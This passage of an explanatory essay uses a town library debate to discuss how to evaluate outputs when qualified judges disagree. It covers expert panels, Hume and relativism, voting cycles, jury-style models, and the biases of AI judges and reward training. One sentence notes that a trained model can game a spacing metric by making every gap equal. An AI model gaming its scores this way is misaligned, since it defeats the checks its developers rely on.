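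Feedback without reasons is riskier. Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2011 that when 144 students saw each other's estimates of facts such as crime figures, their estimates became more alike and they became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. In a 1991 review of the Delphi method, Fred Woudenberg attributed much of its consensus to pressure to conform.

Discussion does not always reduce disagreement. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts estimated the disease risks of releasing the sihek, a kingfisher from Guam. They used a method related to Delphi called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which people estimate separately, discuss the results and then estimate again. Between the rounds, the experts' disagreement increased on nine of the 20 quantities, decreased on seven and stayed the same on four.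 There was little sign that the experts had conformed to one another or that sharing information had resolved their disagreements.

The council could have its members write down their recommendations before anyone speaks, as Wahid and colleagues suggest for doctors in hospital case meetings, so that there is a record of their original views. It could also include a few questions with known answers and check whether discussion improves the members' answers. Best of all, it could run two separate panels. If each reaches a consensus but the two differ, the consensus depends on who was on the panel. Hesselberg and colleagues call independent panels the most direct test of a panel's reliability, though usually too expensive.

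Questions of value need even more care, because evaluators who come to agree on them are no closer to a fact. A resident may still change their mind for a good reason, such as hearing from a carer who has nowhere else to take a disabled child. Asking the resident for a private verdict a month later would help show whether they were persuaded or only being polite.

### What philosophers make of a split panel

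Suppose Aisha and Chloe have been through all the steps. They accept the same facts, they have heard each other's reasons, and they still disagree about the café. Philosophers differ over whether one of them must be wrong.

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) focuses on the judges. It retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a cask. One says the wine is good except for a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good except for a taste of iron. People laugh at both until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. Some people notice more than others, and a later discovery can prove them right.

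Few works of art contain anything that can prove a critic right, so Hume looks for the signs of a good judge: good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges. One objection is that nobody can identify them. Hume replies that whether a critic has practice or is prejudiced is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. Hume also accepts that no standard can remove some differences in taste, which come from temperament and from the customs of a period or country. For example, a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at either age.

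Under Hume's approach, the council would examine its evaluators before counting their votes. It would give no weight to anyone who has never compared two library designs or who stands to profit from the café. Agreement among the qualified evaluators would settle the matter, but a standard of taste cannot resolve a disagreement that comes from differences in temperament.

#### Disagreement without a mistake

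Max Kölbel gave the remaining case its name in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004). One person believes a claim, another believes its opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Many people think this describes disputes about food or humour. But a short argument seems to show that it is impossible:

1. Aisha believes that the café is the better use of the ground floor, and Chloe believes that it isn't.
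2. Either it is or it isn't.
3. Anybody who believes something untrue has made a mistake.
4. So Aisha or Chloe has made a mistake.

One answer is that Aisha means "better by my standards" and Chloe means "not better by mine". Both can then be right, but they no longer disagree, just as two people don't disagree when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". This is hard to accept, because they are plainly arguing about the same ground floor.

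Kölbel changes the third step instead. On this *relativist* view, such a claim can be true from one perspective and false from another, and people are mistaken only if they believe something untrue from their own perspective. Aisha and Chloe then disagree about a single claim without either being at fault. In John MacFarlane's version, truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing the claim. Aisha can therefore call Chloe's verdict false by her own standards, while an observer can see that Chloe would say the same about Aisha's.

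Relativism has trouble explaining why the two should keep arguing if each accepts that the other has made no mistake. A relativist can answer that they have to share a building, so each has a reason to try to change the other's outlook. Relativism is also risky in practice, because anybody who loses an argument about facts could claim to have a different perspective. The factual disputes therefore have to be separated out first.

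#### The realist reply

Realists accept the argument and conclude that Aisha or Chloe is mistaken. The mistaken one may not be to blame, just as a detective can follow good evidence to the wrong suspect. There may be a truth about which layout would make the residents' lives go better, but it may be too complicated for either judge to see. On this view, saying that neither has made a mistake really means that nobody can show which of them has.

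History supports this reply in some cases, since people once treated many cruel customs as mere differences of outlook. The reply is less convincing for small matters of taste, where it is hard to say what the hidden fact would be. The realist also has to explain why people with the same evidence don't move closer to agreement. Fatigue and self-interest explain some of this, but repeating the judgement and excluding evaluators with a stake in the outcome should already have removed much of their effect.

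The positions give the council different advice about an expert panel that remains split:

| Position | What the split means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Some judges may be unqualified, or temperaments differ | Check the judges, then accept what is left |
| Relativism | Each verdict can be right from its own perspective | Keep the verdicts apart and decide whose perspective counts |
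| Realism | At least one side is wrong | Lower confidence and look for more evidence |

Realists and relativists interpret an average score differently. If five judges give the café 9 and five give it 3, a realist can treat 6 as an estimate of its true merit, as long as the judges' errors are independent and tend to cancel out. To a relativist, 6 is a score that no judge gave and that isn't true from any judge's perspective. The realist also sees more value in further research, because he expects it to reveal who was right.

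The council can act without settling the philosophical question, because Hume, the relativist and the realist would all tell it to repeat the judgements, share the information and check the facts. After that, it can compare the cost of another study with the chance that the study would change anyone's verdict. If Aisha and Chloe both say that no finding about noise, cost or visitor numbers would change theirs, even a realist has little reason to pay for more measurements.

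## Evaluating outputs under several legitimate standards

Suppose the council has checked the facts and repeated the judgements, and Aisha still prefers the café while Chloe still prefers quiet rooms. The council still has to evaluate the plan. Aisha and Chloe's disagreement affects only part of it, so the council should first find out which part.

### Facts, predictions and value choices

The plan's summary might read: "Open-plan layouts increase borrowing, so moving the quiet rooms upstairs will raise visits by 10% and give the town a better library." That sentence combines a factual claim the council can check against the study, a prediction it can test after a year, and a value judgment about what makes a library better.

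The parts depend on each other. If the claim about borrowing is wrong, the forecast loses its support, although it may still come true. Residents who want the café only because they expect more borrowing would have to reconsider, but those who want somewhere to meet would not.

An evaluator can often restate a value choice as a conditional, such as "If the town cares more about a place to meet than about quiet study, the café should go on the ground floor." Aisha and Chloe can both judge whether the plan's evidence supports this claim, even though they disagree about what the town should value.

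Splitting the claims won't reveal what the plan leaves out, such as an estimate of hours of study. The council can ask supporters of each layout what is missing.

Evaluators can agree on the attributes of two answers and still disagree about which is better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 AI judges that chose between pairs of answers. Even when two judges picked opposite winners, they agreed about the answers' attributes 82% to 90% of the time. These figures cover only the attributes on which both judges gave stable judgments, about a quarter of the total, so agreement on the rest may be lower.

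### Five layers of design evaluation

Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to build web pages. They evaluated the pages in five layers:

| Layer | What it does | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard checks | Build the page and test its functions | The page loads and its buttons work | Whether it looks any good |
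| Measurements of the rendered page | Compute text contrast, spacing and similar properties at four screen sizes | The page follows a stated rule | Whether the rule suits this page |
| Rubric judges | Two AI models answer questions written for the task | The models find the requested qualities | Whether people would find them too |
| Relative preference | Comparisons rank eight attempts at the same task | Which attempt is the strongest of the eight | Whether even that one is good |
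| Expert panel | Three to five designers choose between pages without knowing which system made them | Which page these designers prefer | Whether other designers or users would agree |

A page that doesn't load scores zero. Otherwise its training score is a weighted sum, minus a small penalty for length and extra steps. One page scored 0.93 for its functions, 0.89 for the measurements, 0.76 from the rubric judges and 0.67 for relative preference:

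$$0.1 \times 0.93 + 0.3 \times 0.89 + 0.3 \times 0.76 + 0.3 \times 0.67 - 0.02 \approx 0.77$$

The expert panel's choices are not added into this sum, but they help determine which other signals are. A signal must agree with the experts on at least 85% of pairs, respond when someone introduces a fault and then fixes it, give stable results, and mostly resist pages built to fool it. Only 7 of 16 measurements and 6 of 10 rubric dimensions passed. Text contrast and consistent spacing passed, but alignment and choice of colours did not.

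A model can still game the spacing measure by making every gap on the page the same size. Choubey and colleagues planned to catch this with a measure of proximity, which drops when the spacing no longer groups related items. But proximity failed the admission tests, so the training score doesn't include it.

The 85% rule excludes contested values as well as unreliable measures. If designers split 60 to 40 between bold and restrained pages, no measure of boldness can match 85% of their individual choices. The score will therefore mostly cover the parts of design on which experts agree.

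The trained model's pages won 60% of 400 expert comparisons against the untrained model's (95% interval 55% to 65%). That rate could arise if every designer preferred the new pages 60% of the time, or if three out of five designers always preferred them and the other two never did.

### What an average hides

Eight residents score two library plans:

| Plan | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Small café, some quiet seats | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
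| Large café, no quiet seats | 10, 10, 10, 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6 |

If the town has one library, the council may well prefer the plan that nobody hates. But suppose it has two branches close together. Putting the small café in both gives every resident a library worth 6, while putting a large café in one and silent reading rooms in the other could give every resident a library worth 10. The averages don't show this. An AI system that answers millions of people separately is more like a town with many branches, because it can give different people different answers.

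Researchers often discard disagreement among raters before they test an AI judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six people had rated each message from 0 to 4 on two questions. On nearly half of the messages, their ratings differed by at least two points. Studies of this kind usually treat the median or average rating as the right answer.

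#### Why AI judges can seem better than people

Averaging people's judgments can also make an AI judge look better than it is. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that well-prompted AI judges match or exceed human agreement on subjective questions. However, such comparisons can measure the AI judge's agreement with the average of several people, but each person's agreement with just one other individual. An average is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out.

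Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, provide figures that show how much this matters. On one question, the correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.474, while the correlation between an AI judge's scores and one person's averaged 0.418. If we compare the judge with the average of three people instead, its correlation becomes

$$0.418 \times \sqrt{\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.474}} \approx 0.519$$

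The judge now appears to beat the people, although its scores haven't changed. A fair comparison would test both the judge and one person against the average of the other two people. The person then gets about 0.55 and the judge about 0.49.

He and colleagues made the same correction on three software benchmarks, and the best AI judges from the original studies all fell below the human level overall. Some judges still seemed to beat people on the most contested items, but researchers had selected those items because the raters disagreed, which guarantees that the raters look bad. When He and colleagues put a person in the AI judge's place and selected items by the other raters' disagreement, that person also seemed to beat the others on contested code summaries.

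*EuroExec* (2026) describes another way that correlation can make an AI judge look better than it is. An AI judge of executive decision tasks rated the best systems too high and the worst too low. This spread out its scores and strengthened their correlation with people's scores, even though the judge missed much of the subtlety in people's opinions.

### When a majority has no favourite

Voting doesn't always produce a winner. Three residents rank three uses for the ground floor:

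| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Quiet rooms | Café | Children's room |
| Shopkeeper | Café | Children's room | Quiet rooms |
| Parent | Children's room | Quiet rooms | Café |

Quiet rooms beat the café by two votes to one, and the café beats the children's room by two to one. But the children's room beats quiet rooms by two to one, because the shopkeeper and the parent both prefer it. Whatever the council builds, two of the three residents would rather have something else.

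The Marquis de Condorcet described this "paradox of voting" in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*. The majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each resident's are consistent. If the council first votes between quiet rooms and the café and then puts the winner against the children's room, the children's room wins. Whichever option enters last wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the outcome.

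No set of quality scores, including those from a Bradley–Terry model, can fit circular preferences like these. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle.

If three people ranked three options at random, a cycle would appear in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. Cycles seem to be rare in real elections. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule that always turns people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking has at least one of three faults: it sometimes overrides a unanimous preference, it lets a third option affect how two others compare, or it copies one person's ranking.

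### What to do with a split verdict

#### Report the distribution

The simplest response is to publish all the scores. Residents learn much more from "half of you gave this plan 10 and half gave it 2" than from "the plan scored 6".

A distribution shows how many people object but not who they are or why. It may also count people who misread the budget alongside people who dislike cafés, unless the council has already looked for such errors. A small panel can also miss a dispute. If a town splits evenly, three residents chosen at random will all agree a quarter of the time. Even if the distribution is perfectly accurate, the council still has to decide what to do.

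#### Score against a stated standard

The council can give the plan a separate score for each standard. For example, it might give the plan 8 out of 10 as a meeting place and 3 out of 10 as a place to study.

In *TO-Agents*, Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026) judged the shapes of a beam and a phone stand against a stated standard. A designer asked for structures that branch like trees, and an AI judge scored each attempt from 1 to 5 on how well it met that request, not on whether branching structures are beautiful. For each object, the system produced at least one suitable design in 6 of 10 runs.

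A high score against a bad standard is worthless, and whoever writes the list of standards has a lot of power. If nobody lists "somewhere warm to sit without buying anything", no plan will lose points for removing it. People also can't always state their standards fully, which may be why experts' written criteria did so little to help Lin and colleagues imitate the experts' scores.

#### Choose whose judgement counts

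*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that lets its users make this choice openly. Programs for detecting abusive comments usually learn the majority's verdict. This system instead predicts how each person who labelled the data would judge a new comment. The user specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system fills the seats at random from matching labellers, predicts their votes, repeats this 100 times and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

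Moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original data. These juries changed about 14% of the verdicts, mostly on comments people had already disagreed about. The predictions differed from these jurors' real ratings by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

Gordon and colleagues raise several objections to their own system. Someone who chooses racist jurors will get racist verdicts. A group's average can also become a stereotype, which is why the system models individuals and shows how much members of a group differ. Wrong predictions could misrepresent a minority with few people in the data. And a company could use the jury to avoid responsibility for its own policy.

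Imitating individuals is still difficult. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model on each expert's past scores, it exactly matched between 22% and 46% of that expert's other scores. A simulated juror also can't change its mind after hearing a new argument, as a real person could. For a decision as large as a library, the council should ask real residents.

#### Use a fair procedure

The council could also look for a fair way to choose a plan, such as a vote, a lottery or taking turns, instead of looking for the best one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats aligning AI systems with human values as a problem of this kind, in which developers need fair principles for combining people's actual values.

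*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a method that also works when majorities form a cycle. If one option beats every other in a majority vote, a *maximal lottery* always picks it. Otherwise it picks at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative would win against the lottery on average. For the student, the shopkeeper and the parent, the lottery gives each option a one-in-three chance. The café, for example, beats the children's room by one vote, loses to quiet rooms by one, and ties with itself, so on average it only ties with the lottery.

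Random choice is better suited to small, repeated decisions, such as which of several good answers a chatbot gives, than to choosing a building that will last fifty years, where few towns would accept it. In a vote, a majority with a mild preference can defeat a minority that cares a great deal. Even a fair procedure will produce a poor result if the list contains no good options.

#### Who takes part, and which judgements to exclude

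All four approaches depend on whom the council asks. If it surveys only people inside the library, it will miss those who stay away because of the noise. Drawing names at random from all residents is safer, though people who accept the invitation may differ from those who refuse. The council can also recalculate the result for several reasonable mixes of residents. The exact mix matters little if the café wins under all of them, but if a small change in the mix reverses the result, the council should report that.

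Before it sees the votes, the council should decide what justifies excluding a judgement, such as a factual mistake or a financial interest, and it should apply those criteria equally to both sides. It should not exclude a judgement for being unusual, because that would treat every minority view as an error.

Some preferences are unacceptable even though they contain no factual mistake, such as a wish to keep a religious group out of the library. The law and the council's own rules should exclude plans based on such preferences before the vote. The council should state these limits openly, because they are value choices too.

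### AI judges that share a taste

A panel of AI models would be cheaper to consult than a panel of residents, but the models may give the same answer to questions that divide people, which could hide a legitimate dispute.

The best-known evidence of such uniformity comes from models' writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a measure where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

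Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request tend to resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison for thousands of years, and neither study measured how often people would make it today.

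Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. AI judges' scores followed the average human rating less closely on the answers people disagreed about most. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because the average is less certain when people disagree, and one person's ratings might also have followed it less closely.

Mukherjee and colleagues made a better comparison. Three people and five AI judges scored the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two scorers:

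| Question | Two people | Two AI judges | An AI judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the language acceptable? | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Does the answer contain invented facts? | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Does the answer meet the task's requirements? | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two questions, the AI judges agree with each other about as well as people do, but they partly use a different standard. Carelessness alone would not explain this, because careless judges would disagree with each other as much as they disagree with people. Averaging more AI judges brings the result closer to their shared standard, not to the human one. The gap between AI and human judgments is much smaller for task requirements, which are easier to verify.

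Whether an answer contains invented facts is a factual question, so some of the gap must come from mistakes by the AI judges or the people. These figures therefore don't show that the AI judges are just applying a different legitimate standard. The judges included older models such as GPT-4, and current ones may understand these languages better.

### How training can narrow what AI produces

A shared taste matters more when developers train on it. In Choubey and colleagues' method, a model makes eight attempts at a task. The method subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts that scored above average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

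Suppose four of the eight attempts are café plans that an AI judge scores at 0.72, and four are quiet-room plans that it scores at 0.70. The average is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the café plans get +1 and the quiet-room plans get −1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 would give the same values. A small but consistent preference can therefore have a large effect. If each round of training raised the odds of a café plan by a fifth, the share of café plans would grow from 50% to about 97% in twenty rounds.

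If each group's scores came instead from a random resident of an evenly split town, café plans would gain in some rounds and lose in others. On average, training would favour neither side, though chance could still push it towards one.

Choubey and colleagues found that their measure of how distinctive the pages were across different tasks fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.454. It was the only one of their seven targets that the system missed. In the tasks that asked for a particular artistic direction, 80% of the training score came from terms that they say favoured "the judges' central taste". The decline may be too small to matter, but improving the untrained model's instructions raised the measure to 0.53.

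Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied metaphors by changing the instructions, such as by telling models to avoid clichés. Under the strongest instructions, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, and many more answers became too vague to classify.

Ignoring contested outputs can narrow the results too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes that when two AI judges strongly disagree about an output, training should replace its score with the group's average, so that the output has no effect. This is sensible if the disagreement is noise, but it also means that a plan half the town would love gets no reinforcement, while a bland plan that both judges rate slightly above average does.

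### Training judges to disagree as people do

Several groups now train AI judges to predict the whole spread of human ratings. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) keeps an existing judge unchanged and trains a small addition that adjusts its internal activations. The judge gives a probability for each possible rating, and a proper scoring rule compares these probabilities with individual people's ratings, which rewards the judge for reproducing any split in people's opinions.

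Lyu and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and real distributions, where 0 is a perfect match and 0.83 is the maximum. With one small model, the average distance over 14 tests fell from 0.565 to 0.352. But a simpler method that only adjusts the judge's final probabilities reached 0.377. Much of the improvement may come from learning how widely people's ratings usually spread, which is easier than learning which answers divide people.

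Predicting which answers are divisive remains difficult. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was only about 0.3 to 0.45. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports some progress in predicting how ratings are distributed. Its model predicts separate clusters of high and low ratings more often when people are polarised, which could help distinguish a plan that people love or hate from one that everybody finds acceptable.

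A model can match people's judgements better overall and still serve some groups worse than others. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied ratings of cyberbullying severity. A model that reported the full distribution of ratings matched both men's and women's judgements better than one trained on majority verdicts, but the gap in how well it matched the two groups stayed the same.

These judges also learn from whoever rated the training data. A judge that predicts how paid raters disagree about chatbot answers may not predict well how a town's residents disagree about their library. To find out, the council would have to survey some residents and compare their answers with the judge's predictions.
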